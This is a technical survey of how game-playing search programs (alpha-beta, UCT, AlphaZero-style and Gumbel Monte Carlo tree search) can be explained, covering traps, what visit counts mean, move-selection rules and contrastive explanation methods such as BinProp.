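UCT ranked the trap move last on all four boards. At level 5, however, its estimate for that move, a forced loss, was within 0.01 of the estimate for its first choice. An explanation based on these estimates would describe the two moves as about equal.

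More simulations helped only with the shallower traps. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT from the trap position, so that every simulation went through it, and allowed up to ten times the work that minimax needed. The estimate for the level-3 trap soon fell to −1. For traps of level 5 and above it stayed above −0.15, although some runs found a level-7 trap after about five times minimax's effort. UCT was searching too deeply. In the level-7 position, it spent nearly 95% of its time beyond the seven half-moves that mattered, reaching some positions 20 half-moves deep.

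Averaging makes the mistake slow to correct. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate how slow. Suppose $n$ simulations through a move have given an average of $q$ for the opponent, who then finds a forced win, so that every later simulation returns +1. To raise the average to $\tau$, the search needs

$$n \cdot \frac{\tau - q}{1 - \tau}$$

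further simulations. If the first 1,000 averaged 0, it takes about 2,333 more to reach 0.7. The program may well avoid the losing move long before that, since the selection step turns to other moves once their averages are better. But then the losing move gets few further simulations, and its estimate stays close to those of its rivals. The tree may contain the whole winning line for the opponent while the number beside the move suggests a small disadvantage.

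The same paper also covers soft traps, in which the opponent can force a significant advantage rather than a win. In 52% of 50 grandmaster games, minimax searches of two and eight half-moves gave significantly different values for the best move in at least one position. Replacing UCT's random games with GNU Chess's evaluation function made UCT much stronger, but even with 50,000 simulations it was only about as strong as a two-half-move minimax search with the same evaluation. When neither search used chess knowledge, UCT was stronger, scoring 94% against a four-half-move minimax search that evaluated each unfinished position with one random game.

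Later work shows that traps are less of a problem in some games and programs. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) describes a method that backs up minimax values alongside the averages. The method was designed with traps in mind, but the paper reports a failed attempt to construct a position in the game Breakthrough that would show the benefit. Ordinary improvements, such as preferring immediate wins and good captures in the simulated games, already seemed to deal with the traps, as did MCTS-Solver, a variant that marks a position as won or lost once the tree proves it, without waiting for the average to reflect the result. In *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, Ramanujan and Selman used Mancala, where UCT and minimax both play well with little enhancement, which makes the two easier to compare.

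Silver and colleagues confirm that older Monte Carlo chess programs were much weaker than alpha-beta engines. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish in 2017, so a search that averages can play very strong chess when a good network guides it. The 2010 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often AlphaZero would fall into a trap. Its network may detect the danger immediately, or it may give the refuting reply such a low prior that hardly any simulation tries it. Evans and Turrini (2019), in *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees*, still found Monte Carlo programs weaker than alpha-beta programs in positions that require accurate play. They propose that when the search has found a trap after one position, other positions with similar local trees probably deserve a closer look.

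The claims an explanation can justify depend on how the program searched. A search of every move to a depth of six half-moves supports the claim that the chosen move does not lead into a trap of level 5 or less. An ordinary visit count or average, from any number of simulations, does not support that claim unless someone also checks that the tree contains an adequate answer to every reply. A search by an alpha-beta engine that uses the risky shortcuts supports it only with reservations.

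### What an engine could report

If an engine kept the refutation of each rejected move and marked every number as a value or a bound, its report on the example could look like this:

- A is worth exactly 3. The expected reply is A2.
- B is worth at most 2, because of B1. The engine did not examine B2 or B3.
- C is worth at most 3, because of C2. The engine did not examine C3.

This gives the actual grounds for rejecting B and C. It does not support the claim that B loses a queen or that C is better than B. The engine would have to search further to support either claim.

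The marks add almost no overhead. Beal describes the usual method, which stores a two-bit flag with each score, and his own, which needs no flag. His method stores an exact value $n$ as $4n$, "at most $n$" as $4n-1$ and "at least $n$" as $4n+1$. In the example, A becomes 12, B becomes 7 and C becomes 11. Ordinary comparison then ranks an exact 3 above "at most 3", and the program can recover each number's type from its remainder on division by 4.

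Refutations need a little more storage. The transposition table usually holds the refuting reply, unless a later entry has overwritten it. An engine could easily protect one entry for each of the 34 rejected moves in a typical chess position. The UCI protocol also lets an engine label a score as a lower or upper bound and send the line that refutes a particular move.

A list of 34 refutations would still be a summary. Whether a reply holds a rejected move below a certain value depends on what happens after each of the program's possible answers. In a six-half-move search with 35 moves available in every position, that means 1,225 endpoints for each rejected move, and a single refuting line shows only one of them.

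"At most" and "at least" also leave out how reliable the bound is. Beal discusses a search that returns a value of 0 and asks, "But what kind of 0?" It might come from a checkmate or a table of solved endings, from specialised endgame knowledge, or from an ordinary evaluation. He proposes to keep these apart by passing up a range for each more reliable level and a single number for the least reliable. One of his examples, in which 999 stands for infinity, has a range from −999 to 999, a second range from 0 to 999, and the number 1.2. The first range means that nothing is certain, the second means that there is reliable evidence for a value of at least 0, and the number is the ordinary evaluation.

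An engine could mark risky cuts in a similar way, but a yes-or-no mark would not help much, because in a deep search the bound on almost every root move depends on at least one risky cut. Nearly every line of the report would carry the same warning. ProbCut, a method that Plaat describes, could provide more detail. It uses a shallow search to estimate the probability that a deeper search's result would fall outside the window, and drops the branch only if that probability is high enough. An engine could report the probability for a single cut, but combining many of them is harder. If a conclusion depended on 100 independent cuts, each 99% likely to be right, it would hold about 37% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because real cuts are not independent and many wrong ones don't change the chosen move.

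## Visit counts and what they measure

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a visit count for every legal move at the root, including the rejected ones. A formula determines where each simulation goes, and the quality of the moves is only one of its inputs. A viewer who sees 600 simulations on A, 150 on B and 50 on C could easily mistake the counts for a vote that A won with 75%.

### The selection rule

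Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write out the rule that AlphaZero and its relatives share. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest score, where the score is

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

- $Q(a)$ is the move's value estimate.
- $P(a)$ is its prior.
- $n(a)$ is its visit count.
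- $N$ is the sum of the visit counts of all moves in the position, so at the root it is roughly the number of simulations run so far.
- $c$ is a constant that the developers choose. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives a default of 1.75, which the engine raises as the visits accumulate.

The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the program visits the move and grows slowly while the program visits others. A move can therefore get visits because its results are good, because its prior is high, or both.

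### A worked example

Suppose a position has two legal moves. Move 1 is slightly better, with a value of 0.52, but its prior is only 0.10. Move 2 has a value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.90. Let $c$ be 1.5. Value estimates change during a real search, but holding them fixed here makes the effect of the other inputs easier to see.

Each visit lowers the bonus of the visited move, so the program keeps returning to whichever move has fallen behind, and the two scores stay almost level. The visit counts therefore follow from setting the scores equal:

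$$0.52 + \frac{1.5 \cdot 0.10 \cdot \sqrt{N}}{1 + n_1} = 0.50 + \frac{1.5 \cdot 0.90 \cdot \sqrt{N}}{1 + n_2}, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = N$$

After 1,000 simulations, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 31.62, and the equation becomes

$$0.02 + \frac{4.743}{1 + n_1} = \frac{42.69}{1 + n_2}$$

The solution is about 155 visits for move 1 and 845 for move 2, which gives scores of $0.52 + 4.743/156 = 0.5504$ and $0.50 + 42.69/846 = 0.5505$. After 100,000 simulations, both numerators are ten times larger but the difference in value is still 0.02, so move 1 has about 79,300 visits, or 79%.

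| Simulations | Visits to move 1 (value 0.52) | Visits to move 2 (value 0.50) | Share of move 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 89 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 155 | 845 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 4,260 | 5,740 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 79,300 | 20,700 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 933,000 | 67,000 | 93% |

Only the budget differs between these rows. A program that plays its most visited move would choose the worse move in the first three and the better one in the last two. The counts are equal when

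$$N \approx \left(\frac{2c\,(P_2 - P_1)}{Q_1 - Q_2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2 \cdot 1.5 \cdot 0.80}{0.02}\right)^2 = 14{,}400$$

If the developers doubled $c$, or if the moves were only 0.01 apart, the changeover would come at 57,600 simulations. The worse move never stops receiving visits, but its share falls because in a long search its count grows roughly with the square root of the number of simulations.

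### Winning chances, confidence and quality

A move's share of visits is not its probability of winning. Move 1's share rises from 15% in the second row of the table to 93% in the last, but its value stays at 0.52, an expected score of 76% on AlphaZero's scale. A player's only legal move gets 100% of the visits even if it loses. Two equally good winning moves with equal priors get about half each.

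A visit count is closer to a measure of confidence, because it is a sample size. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses visit counts to estimate how much a move's value estimate might vary, on the classical assumption that the estimate is an average of samples. For the Go program KataGo, *Releases* describes an option that reports the visits for every move in a principal variation and suggests using them to judge how reliable the later moves are. But confidence in a move's value is different from confidence that the move is best. After 1,000 simulations in the example, the program has far more evidence about move 2 than about move 1, even though move 2 is worse.

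Even a very large visit count doesn't protect against errors that the evaluations share. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can find every winning move. With KataGo's stronger network and 100 visits, the program found a correct move in 73.6% of 22 hard problems. As they increased the budget to 102,400 visits, the success rate first rose and then began to fall. In one problem, only K1 wins. The network gave J13 a high prior, but J13 became less favoured as the search progressed, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to F11, which loses. The network's prior can't explain this, because F11's prior was low.

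These puzzles are decided by half a point and are unusually hard. The same network with 100 visits was right 98.3% of the time on 126 easier positions. Still, a viewer who took the concentration of visits on F11 as certainty would have been wrong, and a longer search would only have strengthened that impression.

Visit counts also do not rank moves by quality. In the worked example, they order the moves wrongly for the first 14,400 simulations, even though the program has the correct values from the start.

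### Moves that the search never tries

AlphaZero gives a move with no visits a value of zero, so the prior is the only property of the move that affects its score, $c \cdot P(a) \cdot \sqrt{N}$. Suppose the favourite has nearly all of the prior and a value of 0.50. With $c = 1.5$, an unvisited move gets its first simulation only when $1.5 \cdot P(a) \cdot \sqrt{N}$ exceeds 0.50 plus the favourite's own small exploration bonus.

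| Prior of the untried move | Simulations before its first visit |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,300 |
| 0.1% | about 113,000 |
| 0.01% | about 11 million |

A move with a prior ten times lower takes about a hundred times longer to get its first visit. A visit count of zero therefore shows only that the network gave the move a prior low enough to keep the search from trying it. If that move is a sacrifice, "The program looked at this sacrifice and rejected it" would be an unfaithful explanation, because the search produced no evidence against it.

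How long an untried move waits also depends on who is ahead. If the favourite were worth −0.50, an untried move, which starts at zero, would already look better, and the program would try it almost at once. With AlphaZero's starting values, a losing program therefore spreads its first visits much more widely than a winning one. Grill and colleagues instead give untried moves the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, which removes this advantage.

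If the search neglects a move in one game, it may also neglect it in later games, because AlphaZero trains its network to predict each move's share of the visits. An unvisited move has a training target of zero, even if it is good. Grill and colleagues point out that the search improves on the prior only for moves it has tried at least once. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search doesn't always ignore the same moves.

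### Choosing the move to play

When the search ends, the program needs a rule for turning its statistics into a move. The obvious rule is to take the highest value estimate, but AlphaZero outside training takes the most visited move. A third possibility is to take the move with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

$$\text{LCB}(a) = Q(a) - z \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

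Here $s$ is the typical scatter of single results, and $z$ sets the degree of caution. With $s = 0.5$ and $z = 2$, the three rules can choose three different moves:

| Move | Visits | Value estimate | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Y | 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Z | 2,500 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Y has the highest value, X has the most visits, and Z has the highest lower bound. Few people would want the program to play Y, because its value is an average of only four results.

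Picking the highest of many such averages makes the problem worse. If twenty moves are all worth 0.20 and each has four visits, the highest average will be about 0.67 by luck (assuming independent, roughly normal errors). The averages also tend to be too high because the search often doesn't find the opponent's best answer in a few visits.

The selection rule soon sends more simulations to a move with a high average value and few visits, so the average usually either falls or holds up over more visits. A high value on only four visits at the end of a search mostly means that time ran out just after the move began to look good.

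The most-visits rule reacts slowly when a search discovers a good move late. Suppose that after 700 of 800 simulations, a move with 50 visits turns out to win. Even if it gets all of the remaining 100, it finishes with 150, and the program will still choose a rival that already had 500. In its matches, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, extended its search when the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed.

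A lower confidence bound is a compromise. KataGo has a setting for it, and a user in the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023) recalls that it raised the program's rating in internal tests. This is weak evidence, though the result is plausible. But the bound accounts only for scatter, not for mistakes that the network repeats. In another of Husna and Müller's puzzles, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one in a deeper search. The losing moves' value estimates and lower bounds both stayed high, so neither would have revealed the mistake.

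An explanation has to include the rule the program used to choose its move. For AlphaZero, "it played A because A had the most visits" accurately describes the last step but doesn't explain why A had the most visits. For a program that chooses by the lower confidence bound, the same explanation would be wrong even about the last step, and another move might have more visits than A.

### Two explanations from Ludii

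Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built an agent that explains its moves in sentences. It runs in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games, and needs no game-specific knowledge. It uses rules to pick out the most notable statistics, then turns them into text with templates.

In an Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe position with nine legal moves, the agent ran 24,465 simulations and played I5, which had 4,922 visits and an estimated winning probability of 54.04%. According to the generated text, the agent did not choose I5 for its winning probability, because G5's was 0.02% higher. G5 had fewer visits, which influenced the result.

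This is accurate, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful. Results lie between −1 and +1, so an average of 4,922 independent results has a standard error of up to 0.014, or 0.7 percentage points of winning probability. The gap between the moves is about 35 times smaller than that. A reader may think the agent rejected a better move for some deeper reason, when the two moves were effectively tied. A better explanation would be "I5 and G5 scored about the same, and the agent played the one it had examined more."

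In the Gomoku example, where players try to get five stones in a row, the agent had 221 legal moves and ran 4,671 simulations. It played K12, which had 1,111 visits and an estimated winning probability of 54.91%. The explanation lists 95 moves with higher estimates. The best, M14, is 45.09 percentage points higher, which puts it at 100%. The explanation classes 89 moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses, yet it calls the position balanced. If even one of those 89 moves really won, the position would be winning.

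The most likely cause is tiny samples. The agent used almost a quarter of its simulations on K12, which left an average of about 16 for each of the other moves. It divided these unevenly, with 95 visits for one listed rival and five for another. If the agent tries a move once and wins that simulated game, the move's estimated winning probability is 100%. If it had tried most moves only once or twice, we would expect roughly equal numbers of "likely wins" and "likely losses". The published example omits M14's visit count, the number a reader would most need.

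The explanation instead attributes the choice to the moves' AMAF ("all moves as first") scores. An AMAF score averages the results of all simulations that include the move, not just those that start with it, so the sample is much larger. The rival with five visits had 1,090 AMAF results. GRAVE, an addition to the search, uses these scores to steer simulations, and M14's score was 2.94% worse than K12's. So the AMAF score may well have contributed to the choice, but only a second search without GRAVE could show whether it was decisive. The explanation still presents M14's 100% as if it were a serious estimate.

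The agent does better when the search has proved a result. In a game of Breakthrough, one move had only 204 visits out of 1,599 simulations and an average of 0.46, but the search had proved that it wins by force. In Connect Four, a move with five visits had a positive average of 0.20, although the search had proved that it loses. Neither the counts nor the averages show these results, but the generated text for both positions begins with the proven win. Kowalski and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and plan to improve the wording with a language model. Better wording would not help with Gomoku, where the problem is the choice of statistics.

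### Counts as a compromise

Grill and colleagues give visit counts a precise meaning. They show that AlphaZero's visit shares approach the solution of an optimisation problem that nobody had in mind when designing the rule. Let $y(a)$ be the share of move $a$. The problem is to choose the shares that maximise

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a) \ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the average value of a move picked at random according to the shares. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from the priors and is zero when they agree. Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty regularisation. Its weight is

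$$\lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The weight falls as the search continues. In the two-move example, it is 0.0473 after 1,000 simulations and 0.0047 after 100,000, which is why the same difference in value counts for so much more in the longer search. The penalty is infinite if a move with a positive prior has a share of zero, so the ideal shares never drop a move completely.

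The solution is

$$y(a) = \lambda_N \frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the shares add up to 1. For 1,000 simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.5505. Move 1's share comes to 15.5% and move 2's to 84.5%, matching the earlier calculation. The value of $\alpha$ is also the level at which the two scores met. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the solution in just these terms, as the set of shares that makes the scores of all moves equal.

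The formula also suggests a better way to read the counts, which is to divide each move's share of visits by its prior. This ratio, $y(a)/P(a) = \lambda_N/(\alpha - Q(a))$, is larger for moves with higher values. In the example, it is 1.55 for move 1 and only 0.94 for move 2, so the ratios rank the moves correctly even though the counts do not. A display of both the prior and the visit share would show that move 1 had risen from 10% to 15.5%, which was not yet enough for the program to play it. Leela Chess Zero can print the priors and visit counts needed for this, along with each move's value estimate and exploration bonus. The ratio is only a rough guide when value estimates have changed a lot during the search, because visits made under earlier estimates still count.

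Real counts also differ from the ideal shares because they are whole numbers. Grill and colleagues prove that if the ideal shares stay constant, no move's share of the visits differs from its ideal share by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, where the visit shares are adjusted slightly by adding one visit to every move. For 35 legal moves ($|A|$) and 800 simulations ($N$), this bound is about 4 percentage points. For 18 moves and five simulations, it is about 74 points, which guarantees very little.

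Their experiments are consistent with this. They modified MuZero to use the exact solution in place of the counts and tested it on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With five simulations per move, the modified program did much better than the original. From about 24 simulations on, the two performed comparably. At 50 simulations, choosing the action by the exact solution instead of by visit counts made no noticeable difference.

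In a reasonably long search, a visit share can be read as a preference for value and agreement with the prior combined, and the budget determines how much each one matters. The shares also depend on the selection formula, so two programs could agree on the value of every move and still divide their visits differently. UCT, the older method without a network, also leads to shares that balance value against a penalty, but the penalty uses a different measure of distance, which *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) identifies as the Hellinger divergence.

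### Gumbel search, where counts record rounds

Visit counts have yet another meaning in a newer family of programs. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) starts from an example in which a short search makes play worse. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program can run only two simulations. If it examines the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one, it always gets 0. Picking a move at random according to the priors, without searching, would get 0.2 on average.

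Their remedy changes how the program treats moves at the root:

1. The program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each prior and keeps the highest-scoring moves, for instance 16. This amounts to drawing 16 different moves at random according to the priors, so an unlikely move has a small chance of inclusion.
2. It divides the simulations into rounds. Within a round, every remaining move gets the same number, and after each round the worse half drops out.
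3. It ranks the moves by the sum of the noise, the logarithm of the prior and the value estimate, with the value estimate multiplied by $50 + n_{\max}$, where $n_{\max}$ is the highest visit count so far. The last survivor is the move it plays.

*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical engineering, gives a concrete allotment. The rounds have 16, 8, 4 and 2 moves, and each move gets 3, 6, 12 and 28 simulations respectively. Adding these up gives the final counts:

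| Moves | Dropped | Visits to each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | after round 1 | 3 |
| 4 | after round 2 | 9 |
| 2 | after round 3 | 21 |
| 2 | finalists | 49 |

A count of 9 shows only that a move survived one round and was eliminated in the next. The eight moves with three visits each may differ greatly in value. The chosen move and its closest rival both have 49 visits, so the counts don't show which one the program chose. A chart of visits would make the choice look close, even if one move was winning and the other was only the best of the remaining moves.

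The two moves from the worked example show how much the methods differ. Danihelka and colleagues set the noise to zero for test games of Go. Move 2's higher prior then gives it an advantage of $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.10 \approx 2.20$ points, and move 1's higher value gives it an advantage of $0.02 \cdot (50 + n_{\max})$. Move 1 overtakes move 2 once each has about 60 visits, or 120 simulations in all, compared with 14,400 under AlphaZero's rule. This comparison favors the Gumbel method because the values in the example are exact. With a scatter of 0.5, an average of 60 real results has an uncertainty of about 0.065, more than three times the gap between the moves.

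The method helps most in short searches. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas the Gumbel version learned with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions were at least as strong as the originals in full-size Go and chess.

Later programs that use this search no longer use root visit counts as a measure of preference, even internally. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of these algorithms on several games, explains that the root search samples too few moves for their visit shares to serve as a training target, so the network learns from value estimates instead. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the same practice. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, which treats counts as sample sizes, also uses a Gumbel version of AlphaZero.

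In the full version of their method, Danihelka and colleagues have the program choose moves below the root so that the visit shares match a policy computed from the priors and value estimates. A larger share there indicates a stronger preference, unlike at the root. A tool that explains such a search can follow the most visited moves below the root to build a principal variation, but it has to start with the move the program actually played, because the two finalists have the same number of visits at the root.

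## Contrastive explanations: why this move and not that one

Someone who asks a program to explain a move usually has another move in mind. Visit counts and value estimates show that the search favored the chosen move, but not what is wrong with the other one. A contrastive explanation accounts for the choice by describing a difference between the two moves.

### Fact and foil

A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?". P is the fact, the event that happened, and Q is the foil, the event that didn't. Miller (2017) takes these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social-science research on explanation. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning,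 because being hot would be just as good a reason to do that.

The end of a famous chess study works the same way. White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and it is White's turn. White wins by promoting the pawn to a rook on c8.

- *Why a rook and not a bishop?* A king and rook can force checkmate, and a king and bishop cannot.
- *Why a rook and not a queen?* After White makes a queen, Black can force a draw by stalemate.

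Neither answer fits the other question, because a queen can force checkmate even more easily than a rook, and a bishop would not lead to the stalemate.

The foil can also be a move by a different program. Suppose a weaker program promotes to a queen here, and someone asks why the two programs differ. Both face the same position, so the stalemate alone doesn't explain the difference. The explanation has to mention the search, for instance that the weaker program stopped searching one half-move before the stalemate.

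In *Making a Difference*, Lipton compares three accounts of what a contrastive answer has to contain. In the simplest, the answer explains the fact by itself and then adds that the fact ruled out the foil. Programs often give this kind of answer. "A had the most visits" explains why the program played A, and since it can play only one move, it did not play B. Lipton objects that such an answer would be equally good for every foil, whereas a question about the bishop and one about the queen need different answers.

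The philosopher David Lewis proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. His example is that he went to Monash University in 1979, and not to Oxford, because Monash had invited him. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's own account requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. By that standard, "move A attacks the enemy rook" doesn't explain why the program chose A over B if B also attacks the rook.

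Lipton leaves open what to do when there are several differences, particularly when they work against each other. This often happens in games, where one move may win a pawn but weaken the king, while another does neither.

### Three answers to one question

A program could explain why it chose a rook over a queen by giving a refutation line, totals from the two subtrees, or a feature a chess player would recognise.

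*A refutation line.* After White makes a queen, Black checks by moving the rook to c4. White has to capture the rook or lose the queen. Once the queen captures, Black is stalemated, because the white king covers b1 and b2 and the queen covers a2. A reader can play this out on a board.

The line is only half of the contrast, since Black can give the same check after White promotes to a rook. The white rook then captures on c4 without covering a2, so the black king has to go there, and the rook mates on a4. The check on c4 explains the choice only if the reader knows that it draws against the queen and loses against the rook. A program that shows the principal variation after each move would probably leave out the losing line, because the check is not Black's toughest defence against the rook.

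*Totals from two subtrees.* Black has 15 legal replies to either promotion. All 15 lose against the rook, but one of them, the check on c4, draws against the queen. Suppose Monte Carlo tree search evaluates every position correctly, with 1 for a win and 0 for a draw. After one simulation of each reply, the rook averages 1.00 and the queen $14/15 \approx 0.93$, so the two look nearly equal. If the next 285 simulations through the queen all go to the check on c4, the queen's average falls to $14/300 \approx 0.05$. The gap between the averages is then close to the true difference between a win and a draw, but the averages don't show that the draw is by stalemate.

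Totals across simulations are more useful when no single line decides which move is better. For example, they could show that a knight is lost in 40% of simulations after one move and in 15% after another, a difference that a player couldn't see from any single line.

A contrastive explanation can name a feature that differs between the positions after the two moves. A chess teacher might explain that promoting to a queen takes away Black's last free square, while promoting to a rook leaves it open. This explanation is shorter than the line of moves, and the pupil can apply it in other positions. But many feature differences are irrelevant. "White has a queen" is also true after one promotion and false after the other, and a pupil who took that as the reason would wrongly conclude that queens are bad.

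*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which look for a small change in the input that would change the outcome. A counterfactual explanation here would be that if Black also had a pawn on h7, there would be no stalemate, and White could win with a queen too. This is helpful, but it describes a different position from the one being played.

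### Baier and Kaisers: comparing subtrees

Baier and Kaisers build their explanations for Connect Four and Breakthrough mainly from totals. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row. In Breakthrough, a player wins by getting one piece to the far side of the board.

The first step is to simplify the search tree. The smallest tree useful for explaining why the program prefers d3 to b4 contains the current position, the two moves and the positions they lead to. Explaining a harder choice may require more moves and positions.

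Subtree summarization uses scenarios that the programmer chooses for the game in advance, such as "the opponent has reached this square". The tool estimates the probability of each scenario as the share of the subtree's simulations that reached it. Baier and Kaisers use scenarios because players understand them more easily than value estimates.

The command *explain decision* asks why the program recommends its move. The answer has three parts:

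1. *The expected play.* This is the principal variation with its rival moves, plus a sentence on the expected result. A more detailed version also shows the board after each rival move. For Connect Four it adds which groups of four discs that move would make more or less likely.
2. *The situation on the board.* For Connect Four, the tool lists the groups of four each player will most probably complete, and colours each square according to how strongly it correlates with winning. For Breakthrough, it reports how strongly the survival of each piece correlates with winning, and how the balance of material should develop.
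3. *The contrast.* The tool compares the recommended move with all other legal moves taken together. In Breakthrough, for example, it compares the probability that each piece is captured and the probability that a player reaches each goal square.

Grouping all the alternatives together can hide the one the user cares about. A user who asks *Why this move?* leaves the foil unstated, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an unstated foil is usually only a part of "everything else". Suppose 600 simulations go through A, 150 through B and 50 through C, and the program loses a certain piece in 10% of those through A, 10% through B and 70% through C. For B and C together, the rate is $(15 + 35)/200 = 25\%$. The tool could correctly report that A reduces the risk to the piece from 25% to 10%, but if the user was thinking of B, the risk is 10%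 with either move.

The command *why not*, followed by a move, avoids this problem because the user names the foil. The tool shows the principal variation, then the expected line if the foil replaces the first move, each with its most-sampled alternatives. It then compares the scenarios for these two moves only, so it can describe each position in more detail.

The foil is often the move with the least evidence. If the simulations are independent, the 70% for C has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points with 50 simulations, and it would have one of about 20 points with five. A correlation between a piece's survival and winning can also mislead, because the piece may survive mostly in games that its owner is already winning. In that case, protecting it would not help much.

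Both commands work from the finished search. A user can also walk through the tree and repeat them at any position, or use another command, *think about*, to make the program search a neglected move further. Baier and Kaisers don't try to work out why the user prefers the foil. They remark that a question such as "Why should I make move d3 here instead of b3?" reveals little about the user's thinking. Their tool shows that a program can compute these comparisons from a tree it already has, but without a user study it is unclear whether the comparisons help anyone.

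### BinProp: features that separate two moves

In many positions the foil has no clear refutation and is merely somewhat worse. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for chess ideas that separate the two moves in such cases. Their method is called BinProp, and it has four steps:

1. *Sample continuations.* Stockfish plays on from each of the two moves until it reaches a quiet position, with no check and no immediate win of material. It then branches into several plausible lines. The boards that keep the advantage of the better move are the positives, and the boards reached after the weaker move are the negatives.
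2. *Collect motifs.* A language model proposes 100 motifs, one at a time. Each is a small Python program that returns true or false for a board. BinProp runs it on 100,000 positions in which the player to move stands better and 100,000 in which that player stands worse. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. BinProp keeps a motif if this gap exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a stronger one.
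3. *Match motifs to the move.* BinProp multiplies each motif's gap by a measure of how well it separates the positives from the negatives, and selects the highest-ranked motifs.
4. *Write the explanation.* A script turns the facts behind each motif into sentences, and a language model makes them more readable.

Motifs can also separate the boards by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives, although the pawn has little to do with the advantage. Press and Golubev detect such motifs with nearby negatives, which they create by following a continuation of the better move and replacing a late move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting board still has a pawn on d6, so the motif wrongly returns true. "White has no queen" would fail the same way in the promotion example, since White can promote to a rook and still lose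 the winning advantage later.

This follows Lipton's requirement, quoted by Miller, that fact and foil should have "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". Two lines that split at the first move may have little in common a dozen half-moves later, but a nearby negative differs from a positive only in the last two half-moves.

To test the method, Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move gave an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, and the foil was at least 0.75 pawns worse. They left out forced mates, where the engine's line is already an explanation. They gave the language model four positives and four negatives, then tested how accurately its motifs classified eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so a high score requires high accuracy on all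 three groups.

| Language model | Mean score, direct prompting | Mean score, BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

With direct prompting, the models often described incidental features of the position. One motif from Fable 5, which checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5, was true of every nearby negative and scored zero. BinProp raised the average for all eight models, although the confidence interval for DeepSeek's gain includes zero.

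These percentages are not success rates. A program that tossed a coin for every board would get about half of each group right but average only about 35%, because the lowest of three such results averages a little under three out of eight. That is still more than any model in the table. Real motifs tend to give the same result on similar boards, so a motif that fails will often score zero where a coin would score three or four out of eight. The table is good evidence that BinProp finds motifs that are less accidental than those from direct prompting, but it doesn't show that BinProp can explain 30% of moves.

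For four of the models, Press and Golubev also replaced their ranking with a random choice among the motifs that fitted the sampled boards. The scores hardly changed. So there may be several equally good differences between two moves, as in Lipton's problem of several differences, and the ranking gives little reason to call one of them the main one.

In Go and shogi, BinProp again improved the scores of all eight models. In draughts it improved seven, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

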